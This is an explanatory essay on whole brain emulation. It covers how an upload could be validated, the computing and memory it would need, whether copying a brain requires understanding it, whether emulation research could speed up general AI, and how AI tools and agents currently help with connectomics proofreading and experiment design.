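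In ZAPBench, the field's most advanced test, a model must use 10 seconds of recorded activity from more than 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish to predict the next 30 seconds. A month is about 86,000 times longer than 30 seconds. Other researchers have proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which a virtual animal has to behave like a real one in unfamiliar surroundings. Many bad models would fail this test, but a well-trained AI that works nothing like a brain might pass.

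The Carboncopies Foundation therefore wants tests of what happens inside the model. The model's neurons should fire in the same patterns as the living animal's, including when the animal isn't performing a task, and an upload should carry the individual's specific memories. This is the right standard for uploading, but it's hard to apply to humans because researchers can record so few neurons in a living human brain.

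Flies would allow an inexpensive first test. Even genetically identical flies have individual habits; some consistently prefer to turn left and others right. Researchers could measure this preference in 20 flies, scan their brains, and ask modellers who hadn't seen the results to predict each fly's preference by running its emulation. Guessing would get about 10 right, so 18 correct predictions would be hard to attribute to chance. In a second test, researchers could train half the flies to avoid a smell before scanning them, and see whether the modellers could tell which half. Success would be better evidence for uploading than a video of a simulated fly eating a banana, because it would show that the scan had preserved something particular to one animal.

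Before the scan, a volunteer could write down memories that appear in no other record and seal the account. If the upload knew those memories, it would be much more than a model built from the volunteer's diaries. Psychologists could also give the upload the same tests of memory, temperament and values that the volunteer took before the scan.

All of this works best on the first day, because by the end of the month the upload should have changed, as people do. Psychologists could test a few hundred ordinary people twice, a month apart, and check whether the upload had changed by a similar amount. But those people would not have been through anything like waking up inside a computer. If the upload had become anxious and withdrawn, that might be a fault in its plasticity rules or a reasonable response to its situation. If it had hardly changed, it might be resilient or failing to learn.

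Unlike doctors, researchers could restart the upload from the same saved state. If they ran twenty copies through the same month and most slowly lost interest in their children, something would clearly be wrong with the model. But each copy might be a person, so this would be a terrible way to test the model. Even if all twenty seemed fine, they could still share an error whose effects take five years to appear.

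### How much computing would it take?

Estimates vary enormously because nobody knows how much detail is necessary. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom's figures for a human brain ranged from 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second. Zanichelli and colleagues work out two cases in the lower part of that range:

- The simpler one uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, with synapses whose effect rises and fades after each spike.
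- The richer one uses Hodgkin–Huxley neurons with five compartments each, and synapses that run down and recover.

Both cases leave out long-term plasticity, neuromodulation and glia, so a brain simulated either way could not form new memories. A single modern graphics chip could run a worm or fly brain, and a fairly small cluster could run a mouse brain. A human brain would need a very large cluster, but no bigger than Colossus, which xAI had built with 100,000 chips by the time of the estimate.

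Nearly all of the computation goes into updating synapses. Updating each of 170 trillion synapses every tenth of a millisecond, at eight operations per update, would take about 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second. Colossus could in theory perform 10^20, but only on the dense arithmetic of AI training, which is unlike the computation in a brain simulation. Most of the updates are unnecessary, because human neurons at rest typically fire only 0.5 to 4 times a second. Software that updates a synapse only when a spike arrives could cut the computation by a factor of a hundred or more.

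It would not reduce the memory needed, because the computer has to store every synapse, active or not. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses take up 2.7 petabytes, and the extra variables for long-term plasticity could roughly double that. A reasonable range is 3 to 5 petabytes. Chips like those in Colossus hold 80 gigabytes each, so one person would need about 37,500 to 62,500 of them. An estimate of 10,000 to 40,000 such chips would mostly require compressing the data or deleting the weakest synapses, and nobody has tested what deleting synapses would do to a person. Newer chips hold 288 gigabytes each, so about 10,400 to 17,400 of them would be enough without compression.

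If 80-gigabyte chips cost $2 an hour to rent, the upload would cost $75,000 to $125,000 an hour to run. A government could afford that for one upload, but a whole population couldn't survive as software unless prices fell a very long way. The number of synapses is also uncertain. Zanichelli and colleagues give a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion for the whole brain, and the memory needed would rise or fall with that number.

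Speed is a separate problem. A simulation of the human cerebellum with 68 billion neurons, run on Japan's K supercomputer, was 578 times slower than real life. Better chips and software should close that gap, but some plans for uploading need the simulation to run much faster than real time. At a thousand times human speed, a tenth of a millisecond of brain activity has to fit into 100 nanoseconds, in which light travels only 30 metres. The machine could be perhaps ten times wider than that, because signals between distant parts of a real brain take several milliseconds to arrive, so the chips wouldn't have to exchange every spike at every step. But connections between chips have improved by only about 1.4 times every two years, compared with 3 times for the chips themselves. Running an upload at that speed would probably take hardware designed for the purpose, and renting more chips wouldn't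 be enough.

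## Must the mind be understood before it can be copied?

Whatever the hardware, somebody has to write the functional model that runs on it, and people disagree about how much the model's writers would have to understand first. The knowledge claim is that if they have to understand how the brain thinks, the same research could teach them to build general AI, and someone might do that before the first upload was ready.

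### Copying the parts

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish detailed knowledge of how the cells in a piece of cortex connect and respond to signals from functional understanding of why they are arranged that way. They argue that emulation mainly needs the details, which are a database of the brain's parts and the local rules that take it from one moment to the next. For example, if waves of synchronised activity help people tie separate features into a single concept, a correct model of the neurons would produce those waves even if its makers didn't know what they were for. Sandberg (2013), in *Feasibility of whole brain emulation*, describes this as copying biological intelligence "without necessarily understanding it".

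Anyone can copy a program that factors enormous numbers and run it on another computer without knowing how the program works. But this is only possible because engineers know exactly what a processor does with each instruction, and nobody understands neurons that well.

Hanson argues that researchers would only need to understand the parts of brain cells that carry signals. He reasons that the brain's main job is to process signals, so evolution should have kept those parts fairly separate from everything else going on in a cell. He says this separation has already let people build artificial ears and eyes, and he expects them to understand the signals of individual brain cells "within a millennium at the most". Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, quotes this argument in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023) in order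 to disagree with it. Hanson's forecast is safe, but it gives little reason to expect uploading before general AI.

Artificial ears are also a poor fit for Hanson's argument. A cochlear implant splits sound into bands of frequencies and sends each band to a different part of the hearing nerve, without copying the cells of the ear. Engineers could design it because they knew what the ear does.

Sandberg and Bostrom think copying a mind requires some understanding of it. Researchers need theories to decide which data matter, and enough knowledge of healthy brains to notice when a model goes wrong. Understanding can also save computing power. A model of every atom in a brain would require little knowledge beyond physics, but probably no computer could run it. A model built from whole brain regions would take little computing power to run, but its makers would have to know what each region computes.

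### Which details matter?

Byrnes imagines two versions of an upload's source code. One is a very long list of neurons, with the properties and connections of each. The other looks like ordinary machine learning code, with readable names such as "value function", plus a giant file of numbers that holds one person's memories, beliefs and desires. Byrnes expects only the second to work. To write it, researchers would have to reverse engineer the brain, working out what each part does for the animal and how.

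The best of Byrnes's eight examples is about breastfeeding. While a mother's young suckle, certain neurons in her hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, fire together every few minutes. Each burst releases a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into her blood, which makes the milk flow. No synapses or electrical junctions link these neurons, so it was unclear how they synchronized. The neuroscientist Gareth Leng's group and others spent about twenty years working it out. In Leng's 2008 computer model, the cells release oxytocin and other chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals, and these chemicals drift to neighbouring cells.

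One sentence can describe what the neurons do, but researchers took decades to reproduce that behaviour in a model of the individual cells, even though the cells were unusually easy to study and the researchers knew what behaviour they wanted. Someone who copied a brain without understanding it wouldn't know that the pulses were missing.

Another example is that an animal learns to avoid a new food if it feels sick a few hours after eating it. In 2015 Adaikkan and Rosenblum found a likely mechanism in the insular cortex, a region that handles taste. A new taste sets off two chemical changes in its neurons within about half an hour. One lasts until around three hours after the taste, and the other until around eight. A lab that tested these neurons assuming that only the last few seconds matter would get results that made no sense.

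Byrnes suspects that ordinary thinking depends on slow changes like those that let people learn to avoid bad oysters, so an upload without such changes might lose more than an ability few people would miss. They could be why an idea comes back more easily if you last thought about it three hours ago than if you last did so yesterday. Many receptors work by starting a chain of chemical reactions inside the cell, which can change almost anything about the cell over almost any length of time. A model built from the parts up would need to get these chains right for every kind of neuron that has them.

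Byrnes doubts that the brain has far fewer kinds of neuron than kinds of circuit. If it did, copying the parts might still be less work than understanding the circuits. In the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex, some synapses join three neurons instead of two, and one of the three sends its output from a dendrite. If the brain has many such oddities, the list of parts could be as long as the list of circuits. The number of circuits is also limited, because humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes to build the entire body. Byrnes guesses that the brain has a few thousand distinct circuits at most. But the same genes have to specify the parts, so this limit suggests that both jobs are finite without showing which is easier.

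The examples support a more general argument that nobody can tell which details of a circuit are essential without knowing what the circuit is for. For instance, neurons can store some information by switching genes on and off. Byrnes accepts the usual view that people learn mainly through changes at synapses, but doubts that a model that left out gene activity would still behave correctly. If researchers knew what a circuit did, they could work out what they would lose by leaving gene activity out, and perhaps find a shortcut. Without that knowledge, if their simulation didn't match the data, they couldn't tell whether the mismatch was trivial or fatal.

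Researchers could also find out which details matter by building a very detailed model of a small piece of tissue, checking it against the living tissue, then removing one detail at a time to see what changes. They wouldn't need to know what the tissue is for, but they would need an accurate model to start with, and they would detect only the changes in behaviour they thought to measure. For example, a ten-second test would miss the taste neurons' eight-hour memory.

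Another of Byrnes's examples is weaker than it looks. It comes from a book that Byrnes admits not having checked, and concerns the thirty or so neurons that produce the rhythms of a lobster's stomach. Decades of work have not fully explained how they do it, yet in 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom listed this circuit among the few that researchers had modelled in realistic detail. A model can reproduce a rhythm that nobody can fully explain, and an emulation only has to reproduce it. The book's finding that the same neuron can behave very differently in two lobsters is more worrying, because it means a generic model of each type of neuron might not be enough to copy an individual.

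Randal Koene has ended up between the two sides. Koene used to stress that scanning enough of a brain and putting the right mechanisms together could produce a working copy, but has since called that "a bit naïve", because it assumes that researchers collect the right data and choose the right model, and they have to test both. To check a model of the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories, they must first know how a human hippocampus normally works. In Koene's example, uploading someone called Steve would take a great deal of knowledge about human brains in general, but the scan could supply most of what is particular to Steve.

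This is probably the most defensible position. It is close to that of Sandberg and Bostrom, who also want enough understanding to test the model, but it would take much more research than the slogan about copying without understanding suggests.

### Does finer detail replace understanding?

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum raises another objection to blind copying in *Everything and More*. Drugs can quickly calm or excite someone, or cause hallucinations, probably without altering a single connection between neurons, so a wiring map leaves out chemistry that shapes a person's character. Mandelbaum asks whether a copy of your wiring would really be you if you were energetic and it was a "sickly sloth".

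Mandelbaum thinks this leaves two options. Either consciousness depends on the biological hardware itself, so no computer copy would have it, or the functions that matter take place inside neurons, perhaps at the scale of single molecules. The second option still allows uploading in principle, but Mandelbaum argues that it removes the appeal of emulation, which was that people wouldn't need to know how the whole brain works. They will need to know more as the level of detail gets finer.

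That argument uses "know" to mean both having facts and understanding them. A finer model needs many more facts, but Sandberg and Bostrom point out that it tends to need less understanding, because physics and chemistry are simpler than what a brain region computes. They also never proposed copying the wiring alone. Mandelbaum's objection is still a serious practical problem. No computer could track every molecule in a brain, so modelers have to decide what to leave out, and Byrnes argues that they can't decide well without understanding how the brain works.

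Mandelbaum also worries that an upload might never do anything. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so a copy without feelings might have no desires. It would then be a giant calculator that nobody understood or knew how to control. This seems a fair warning about models that omit the chemistry of motivation. But a model that includes everything that causes a person to get out of bed and go to work should do the same, whether or not it feels anything.

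### Could a machine learn the rules by watching?

A commenter on Byrnes's post describes a plan that avoids most of the biology. Researchers would put a mouse in a laboratory full of cameras and sensors, and train a neural network to make a virtual mouse behave exactly like the real one. They would then train a second network to predict the first one's settings from a brain scan. The commenter says that, strictly speaking, this requires no neuroscience.

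In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Alan Turing gave a reason to doubt that, if people followed fixed rules, others could discover those rules by watching them. He had written a small program, using only 1,000 units of storage, that replied to any sixteen-digit number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict how it would answer a new number. If the rules of so small a program are this hard to work out from its replies, a brain's behaviour might reveal very little about how it works.

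Brains may be easier to predict than Turing's program in one respect, because they usually respond to similar situations in similar ways. This is why neural networks trained on human writing can predict so much of it. But a person may go for years without doing anything that depends on a particular memory. The second network could in theory find that memory in the scan, but it would first have to learn from many brains that researchers had both recorded in detail and scanned. Researchers could collect those data from mice, but they probably never will from humans.

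Using machine learning to fill the gaps could also make the copy less human. The Effective Altruism Forum post that calls emulation research net harmful describes a hypothetical upload that acts just like a person for thirty seconds, then slowly becomes less human as its non-human learning rules take effect. Its makers would have avoided having to understand the brain, but they could end up with a new kind of AI that nobody understood either.

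### From understanding the brain to building general AI

The knowledge claim, together with its usual conclusion, has four steps:

1. Uploading needs reverse engineering of the brain.
2. Reverse engineering reveals the brain's learning algorithms.
3. Those algorithms are enough to build general AI.
4. So general AI comes first.

Uploading probably needs a fair amount of reverse engineering, for the reasons Byrnes and Koene give, but it is less clear that this would reveal anything useful for AI. Eth notes that emulating a brain takes more understanding of details and less conceptual understanding than building an AI loosely based on the brain. For example, the twenty years of work on oxytocin pulses taught neuroscientists a lot about milk release, but it is hard to see how an AI company would use that knowledge.

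An upload that can form memories needs the rules of plasticity, by which synapses change, and someone could reuse those rules without understanding why they work. For example, a lab might put them into a new network of simulated cortex and train it from scratch. Sandberg and Bostrom say that simulated cortical circuits and learning rules might serve as a general learning system. They also say that a high-level understanding of the brain, if anyone reached it, would probably make AI possible.

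If Byrnes's theory of the brain is right, researchers would probably know enough to build general AI well before they knew enough to upload anybody. The theory holds that the cortex and a few other large regions run fairly uniform learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain many small circuits with particular jobs, such as tracking hunger or loneliness. Uploading a person would require all of it, but a brain-like AI might need only the learning algorithms, and its builders could give it whatever drives they liked.

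It is hard to say whether the algorithms alone would be enough for general intelligence. They produce it in people, but people also have a body, innate drives and about twenty years of upbringing. A simulated cortex without any of these might not learn much. But engineers have got so far with cruder algorithms and enormous amounts of data that it would be unwise to count on it failing to learn.

Even then, general AI would not have to come first, because researchers could know how to build it without having built it. If complete scans of human brains were already in storage when researchers worked out the brain's algorithms, uploads and brain-like AI might arrive at almost the same time. Byrnes thinks uploads could come first, but by a couple of years at most, because once people had a reverse-engineered upload, somebody would start changing it. They might train a new one with ten times as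 many neurons in its cortex, or replace its human drives with a single drive to maximise a company's share price.

Even if all four steps are correct, uploading wouldn't need general AI as a tool. A country that enriches uranium for power stations learns most of what it would need to enrich it for bombs, but it doesn't need bombs to generate power. Similarly, a team that was close to uploading someone might well know how to build general AI, and could choose not to. The knowledge claim is therefore plausible as a warning that uploading research could lead to general AI. But it is far from proven, since the details that an upload needs may be of little use for building AI, and it gives no reason to think that humans couldn't do the research themselves.

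General AI may also arrive without any ideas from the brain. The original idea of a neural network came from biology, and so did convolutional networks, a design for recognising images that dates from 1989. But backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, and the transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from mathematics and engineering. Temporal-difference learning, a method of learning from rewards, was published nearly a decade before neuroscientists found that it closely matches how dopamine neurons behave.

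If general AI comes from this line of work, people could build it while knowing very little about how brains think. That would support the timing claim that general AI will arrive before uploading. The knowledge claim matters more to someone like Byrnes, who doesn't expect language models to become general AI and thinks the next big advance could come from understanding the cortex.

### Does emulation research speed up AI?

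Some supporters of emulation want it to benefit other technology. An Asimov Press essay describes emulation models as a tool for studying nature's computational solutions "so that we might deploy them elsewhere". Sandberg and Bostrom list AI among the possible uses of partial results.

The net harmful post describes this as the main danger. Partial emulations, such as an accurate model of one neuron or a small piece of working cortex, would come long before a complete human emulation, and AI companies could take whatever was useful. Copying something that makes brains powerful is easier than copying everything that makes people kind, so the dangerous results would probably come first. One company, Flourish, already has $500 million in funding, and one of its neuroscientists has talked about finding the brain's "core algorithm".

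A secret project could in theory withhold its partial results until it had a complete upload, but the author doubts that anyone could keep so large a project secret for so long. Researchers could also leave out plasticity on purpose, but the author thinks the resulting upload would be about as useful as existing language models.

Byrnes mostly agrees about emulation research, but defends mapping the brain's wiring. A map of an adult cortex mainly records what one animal has learned. It shows much less about how the animal learned it, just as a neural network's final settings don't reveal how engineers trained it. Small laboratories have also published a great deal about the cortex, so a full map would add little that AI companies could use. Mapping would help much more with the hypothalamus and brainstem, where Byrnes thinks human social instincts such as compassion originate. Understanding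 those instincts might help people build AI that cares about others.

This is a good defence of wiring maps if Byrnes is right about which parts of the brain do the learning, but it does not extend to research on how synapses change. The post is more cautious even about the maps, because AI safety researchers have often accepted a small speed-up in AI in the hope of a large gain in safety, and according to the post the results have been bad.

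Eth asks which kind of general AI people should want first. The table gives Eth's comparison of three routes.

| Route | What it mainly needs | How safe Eth expects it to be |
|---|---|---|
| AI built from scratch | AI research and computers | In between: powerful, and hard to give human values |
| AI loosely based on the brain | Conceptual neuroscience and computers | Worst: messy inside, and without built-in compassion |
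| Emulation of a particular person | Detailed neuroscience, computers and tiny probes in living brains | Best: it starts with that person's values |

Eth's curve of safety against similarity to the brain is therefore J-shaped. Safety falls as an AI becomes slightly brain-like, then rises steeply as it becomes a copy of someone. The curve illustrates an argument and is not based on data, but it explains why a failed attempt at emulation could be worse than no attempt. A project that stops early might produce a slightly brain-like AI, which is the least safe kind on this curve.

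Eth's answer is to develop nanoscale probes that can measure what happens inside synapses in a living brain. Eth argues that emulation probably needs these probes, while AI loosely based on the brain might need only general principles, so the probes should help emulation more. Eth accepts that they would still help both. They would also bring brain-like AI closer relative to AI built from scratch. Eth hopes that this matters less than emulation's gain over brain-like AI, because those two routes are likely to finish close together and a small advantage could decide which comes first. Nobody has built such probes at close to the necessary scale, so this plan may also be too slow.

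The effect on AI might be too small to worry about. A rough calculation from 2026 estimates how much sooner general AI would arrive if somebody spent an extra $100 million on emulation research. It assumes that neuroscience accounts for 3% of progress in AI, and that $100 million is about 7% of annual world spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives 0.21% of a year, or about 0.8 days. Lower and higher assumptions give a range from 0.2 to 4 days. On the central figures, even a programme as large as all the relevant neuroscience combined would bring general AI only about 11 days closer for each year it ran.

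The 3% is the weak point because it is a judgement based largely on the history of AI. Neuroscience may have contributed so little in the past because it was not yet advanced enough, and a project close to a working upload would be much further along. Suppose such a project had a 1% chance of discovering a learning algorithm that brought general AI forward by two years. That chance alone would bring it forward by about a week on average. The risk is probably small enough to accept for a wiring map. It is harder to dismiss for research into how synapses change during learning, which is necessary for making an upload that forms new memories.

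## Which parts of the work can AI do now, and which remain?

Even if researchers never learn how the brain thinks, uploading would take an enormous amount of work, and the labour claim is that humans with narrow tools can't do all of it. In *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, davidad ranked the main jobs by how soon AI could speed them up, from easiest to hardest:

1. Computer vision, which turns brain images into a wiring diagram. Deep learning had begun to speed this up substantially in 2017.
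2. Modelling how a nervous system behaves, given its wiring.
3. Smarter microscopy, in which software decides where to point the beam so that fewer electrons or photons give more information.
4. Designing the microscopes and the machines that prepare and slice the tissue.
5. Planning how to manufacture all this equipment cheaply, and dealing with breakdowns and spare parts.

This ranking reflects how hard each job is to automate, not how hard it is for people. davidad put manufacturing last because fully automating it would take something close to a superintelligence that could maintain a fleet of robots by itself. But people already run factories and repair microscopes. The project imagined in the discussion has 100,000 technicians, who would be hard to hire but wouldn't need superhuman abilities.

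Anders Sandberg, who took part in the discussion, described a job that may be harder than any of these, which is explaining why a simulation disagrees with the living tissue it is meant to copy. AI could check the simulator, the scan and the original experiment for mistakes in parallel. If it finds none, somebody still has to work out what the model is missing. If any part of uploading is beyond human researchers, it is probably this one.

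### How software traces neurons

Nobody could trace a brain's wiring by hand. *Improving Connectomics by an Order of Magnitude* (Jain and Januszewski, 2018) notes that a single cubic millimetre of tissue can produce over 1,000 terabytes of images.

In one common method, a neural network starts at a point inside a cell and predicts which surrounding voxels belong to the same cell. It then moves to the edge of the region it has filled and repeats this until it reaches membrane on all sides. Other software detects the membranes first and groups the voxels between them. A separate program finds the synapses and identifies which side of each one sends the signal.

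All of this depends on seeing the membranes, which isn't always possible. The thinnest fibres are about 50 nanometres across, so one that runs parallel to slices 30 nanometres thick may appear in only two of them. A membrane that lies nearly flat within a slice looks like a grey smear instead of a dark line, and a torn slice leaves a gap. The software may then stop too early, which splits a neuron in two, or continue into a neighbouring cell, which merges two neurons into one.

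Even a very low error rate leaves most neurons traced incorrectly, because the software can go wrong at so many points along a long fibre. Suppose a neuron has 5,000 such points and the software gets each one right 99.9% of the time. The chance of tracing the whole neuron correctly is 0.999 to the power of 5,000, or less than 1%. Wrongly joining two fibres even once can also attach thousands of synapses to the wrong cell.

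People therefore have to check the result. FlyWire, the project that mapped a female fruit fly's brain, needed about three million corrections (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics*). That is about 21 per neuron, and fruit fly neurons are tiny.

### How many hours of correction would a human brain need?

Experts took about 3.5 hours per neuron to correct the map of a cubic millimetre of human cortex. At that rate, correcting a map of all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 300 billion hours. This may be an underestimate, because many axons (the long fibres that carry a neuron's output) extend beyond such a small sample, so the experts were correcting only parts of neurons.

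PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google, divides the images into neuron fragments, finds possible ways to join them, and checks whether each resulting shape looks like a real neuron. On axons in mouse cortex, its error rate was about a tenth that of the best earlier software.

PATHFINDER's headline rate of 67,200 cubic microns per hour is the amount of tissue a person can proofread, not the speed of the software. It is up to 84 times higher than earlier estimates for a mouse brain, which implies an earlier figure of 800 cubic microns per hour. At the new rate, proofreading a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours, or 370 people working full time for ten years. The table gives the same calculation for a human brain of 1,400 cubic centimetres, assuming 2,000 working hours in a year.

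| Proofreading rate | Hours for a human brain | People needed to finish in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 800 cubic microns per hour (before PATHFINDER) | 1.75 trillion | 88 million |
| 3.5 hours per neuron (human cortex sample) | 300 billion | 15 million |
| 67,200 cubic microns per hour (PATHFINDER) | 21 billion | 1 million |
| 7 million cubic microns per hour (hypothetical) | 200 million | 10,000 |

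Hiring a million proofreaders is implausible, though at $20 an hour they would cost about $420 billion, which is in the same range as some estimates for the whole project. To manage with 10,000, researchers would need to cut the proofreading work by another factor of 100, slightly more than PATHFINDER did. They might need a larger cut, since human neurons are longer than a mouse's and nobody has tried PATHFINDER on a whole mouse or human brain. But this is a problem of accuracy in a narrow, well-defined task, and narrow AI has been getting better at it quickly.

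### Who did what on the male fly?

On 3 September 2026, Google and the Janelia research campus in Virginia published a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date.

Software did the initial tracing, and people then proofread it with the help of more software. *Autoproof* (2025) describes how an AI model reduced their work by picking out the pairs of fragments most likely to belong to the same neuron. Proofreaders could then find 90% of the correct joins with 20% of the effort.

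The second was for orphans, fragments that don't connect to any known neuron. A million remained unexamined. The model proposed about 200,000 joins accurate enough to go into the final map without human review. These added 2.4 million receiving sites, or about 12 per join, and raised the share of connections in the map by only 1.3 percentage points. Most of the orphans were evidently small, which is why people had left them until last.

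AI did nearly all of the tracing and some of the checking, while people handled many of the cases where the software was unsure. The 90% figure also means that the last tenth of the joins takes four-fifths of the effort. Scientists studying how flies walk can often do without that tenth, but leaving it out would be harder to justify when uploading a person's brain.

### Can general-purpose models proofread?

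If proofreading needed general intelligence, the broadest AI models should be the best at it. So far, small specialised networks are better.

Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026), in *ConnectomeBench2*, say that proofreading limits how fast synapses can be mapped. They collected 716,485 decisions by expert proofreaders on mouse, human, zebrafish and fly brains, and trained a single vision model on them. Li and colleagues used the same collection to test vision-language models, general models that answer questions about images. They showed each model a few slices through one spot and asked whether two coloured fragments belonged to the same neuron, or whether one fragment wrongly combined two neurons, a test on which guessing would score 50%.

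The table shows some of the results for balanced sets of questions. The first two are general-purpose commercial models, which received four solved examples before each question. Qwen is a smaller general model that Li and colleagues trained further on this task, and ConvNeXt is a small image network that they trained only for this task.

| Model | Mouse, wrong splits | Mouse, wrong merges | Fly, wrong splits | Fly, wrong merges |
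|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 76% | 68% | 66% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 66% | 74% | 68% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after further training | 93% | 85% | 87% | 80% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 95% | 86% | 90% | 80% |

The general models did have one advantage when Li and colleagues took models trained on mice and flies and tried them on human and zebrafish tissue. On wrong merges in human tissue, the best general model scored 77% and the best specialist 67%. Broad training seems to help with unfamiliar tissue, which could matter for the human brain, where models have fewer solved examples to learn from. Newer general models might also do better without extra training.

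A score of 95% would still leave people with plenty to do. Suppose 10,000 junctions between fragments contain 100 errors. A model that is right 95% of the time, on both errors and correct junctions, would catch 95 errors, miss 5, and raise 495 false alarms. A person would then have to check 590 junctions instead of 10,000, about one-seventeenth of the work, and the 5 missed errors would remain in the map.

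Researchers had already tried to automate the whole process. *ConnectomeBench* (2025) describes RLCorrector, a 2021 system in which AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, learned by trial and error to detect, classify and fix both kinds of mistake. None of these systems needed anything like general intelligence.

### Better microscopes don't supply the missing data

Narrow AI can also guide electron microscopes already. A system called SmartEM first scans a slice quickly, then uses software to predict which parts are too blurry to trace, such as thin membranes and synapses, and rescans only those parts slowly. This can make imaging about seven times faster.

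AI has made less difference to the models that run on a finished wiring diagram. Software can already adjust thousands of settings until a model's activity resembles a recording, but Zanichelli and colleagues found these models "severely data-constrained". Researchers very rarely have both a structural map and an activity recording of the same brain, and when they do, the map usually lacks molecular detail.

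A better program can't always make up for missing measurements. Suppose a recording shows that a synapse passes 200 units of current. It could have 100 receptors that pass 2 units each or 200 that pass 1 each, and both would fit the recording perfectly. But if the synapse later adds 50 receptors, it will pass 300 units in the first case and 250 in the second, so a model that assumes the wrong case will learn at the wrong speed. To tell them apart, someone has to count the receptors or interfere with them and measure the effect.

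For whole brains too, Zanichelli and colleagues think researchers need experiments that stimulate or silence particular neurons. AI could help choose those experiments, but it would still have to wait for the results.

### What have AI agents done in neuroscience?

AI has quickly changed daily work in neuroscience labs. In The Transmitter's *How, when and why to use agentic AI in our neuroscience labs* (2026), the neuroscientist Nicolas Schuck describes a meeting that March where researchers used AI agents to turn their discussions into simulations within minutes. He says the programming would otherwise have taken days.

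In the largest example so far, OpenAI, the biology company PerturbAI and Scripps Research assigned 1,946 AI agents to an existing atlas of genetic data in October 2026. The atlas covers the effects of disrupting 1,947 disease-related genes, measured across more than 7.7 million mouse brain cells. Each agent took one genetic change, looked at how the cells had responded, and searched the scientific literature for an explanation. The agents finished in 32 minutes. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* presents the work as a way to find the next experiment worth doing.

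Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease* describes two of the leads. Disrupting the gene Dctn1, which is linked to a rare disease with Parkinson-like symptoms, increased the activity of genes that make cholesterol. The agents connected this with earlier research in which cells that couldn't transport cholesterol properly made more of it. They also noticed that Tsc1 and Tsc2, two genes that normally work together, had different effects in some neurons of the cerebellum.

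Researchers do this kind of reading and connecting when they wonder what a model has left out. But the evidence that the agents did it well is limited. Experts compared 20 pairs of reports, each with one report from the many agents and one from a single agent, without knowing which was which. Out of 60 judgments, 45 favoured the many agents, 10 favoured the single agent and 5 were ties. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) notes that these judgments don't establish whether the explanations were true. The comparison also included no reports by human researchers.

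The project's estimate that a person would need months to a year is also a projection. The project multiplied the number of genes and papers by an assumed reading time, and nobody timed a human team. People would surely be much slower than the agents, but the agents started with data that had taken laboratories much work to collect, and most of the equivalent data for uploading doesn't exist.

AI has also started to help collect data. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that an OpenAI model designed biology experiments, robots at Ginkgo Bioworks ran them, and the model used the results to design the next round. This approach can work at least for experiments that laboratory machines can carry out, but tracking a mouse's synapses for weeks while it learns is much harder to automate.

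### Can AI choose good experiments?

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this directly, though on AI research instead of biology. It gave 20 models eight open-ended problems, such as choosing good training data for a language model. Each model could only propose experiments and interpret the results. A separate coding agent wrote and ran the programs, so a model couldn't do well just by being a good programmer.

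Twenty-four human experts worked on the same problems with the same coding agent, and everyone had up to 40 hours on one graphics chip. Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much of that time each model needed to match the best expert attempt on each problem.

Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts. This estimate rests on only eight problems, so the true figure could plausibly be between about 1.2 and 4.4. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, including salary. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

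This would be very useful if it carried over to neuroscience. If each experiment took three months and a human team needed 23 of them in a row, a researcher 2.3 times as efficient would need only ten, and finish in two and a half years instead of almost six. But there are several reasons to expect a smaller gain.

- The problems came with a clear score that usually took less than ten minutes to calculate. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half. Four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop, but nobody has a reliable score for how close a simulation is to being a particular person.
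- The strongest human experts first measured how much their results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. A leading model, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to check. This is a bad habit to bring to biology, where results are noisy and an unlucky batch of cells can waste months.
- Jaffe and Sherburn supplied the problems. They didn't test whether a model can tell which problems are worth solving.

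None of the models' 540 final submissions, the roughly 1,600 other experiments from the best runs, or the human experts' submissions used a component that was new to the literature. The problems may not have needed a new idea, or 40 hours of computing may have been too little to develop one.

### What is the model missing?

In 2023, Sandberg worried that researchers would keep adjusting their models with no clear way forward, and that bad models could go unnoticed because they fit the data well. Sandberg wanted data that would identify the right explanation as well as the right settings, and wrote that AI agents short of AGI "have not yet demonstrated utility" for this problem.

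Part of that remark is now out of date. AI agents can choose experiments well in at least one field and produce plausible explanations for thousands of biological results in an afternoon. But they haven't shown that they can find out why a brain simulation fails and confirm the reason in living tissue. There is little sign that anyone has given them this problem.

Sandberg suggested a way to practise, called the "neural pretty printer":

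1. Take an artificial neural network that performs a known computation.
2. Convert it into a model of realistic, spiking neurons.
3. Fold those neurons into a three-dimensional tangle, like real tissue.
4. Produce fake microscope images of the tangle.
5. See whether the analysis software can work back to the original computation.

Researchers could also use the fake brain to test Sandberg's harder question. Its makers could add a slow chemical signal without mentioning it, then give AI agents the images and recordings and ask why their simulations keep failing. The agents could try thousands of times without waiting for any cells to grow. However, the test can only include hidden ingredients that its makers have already thought of.

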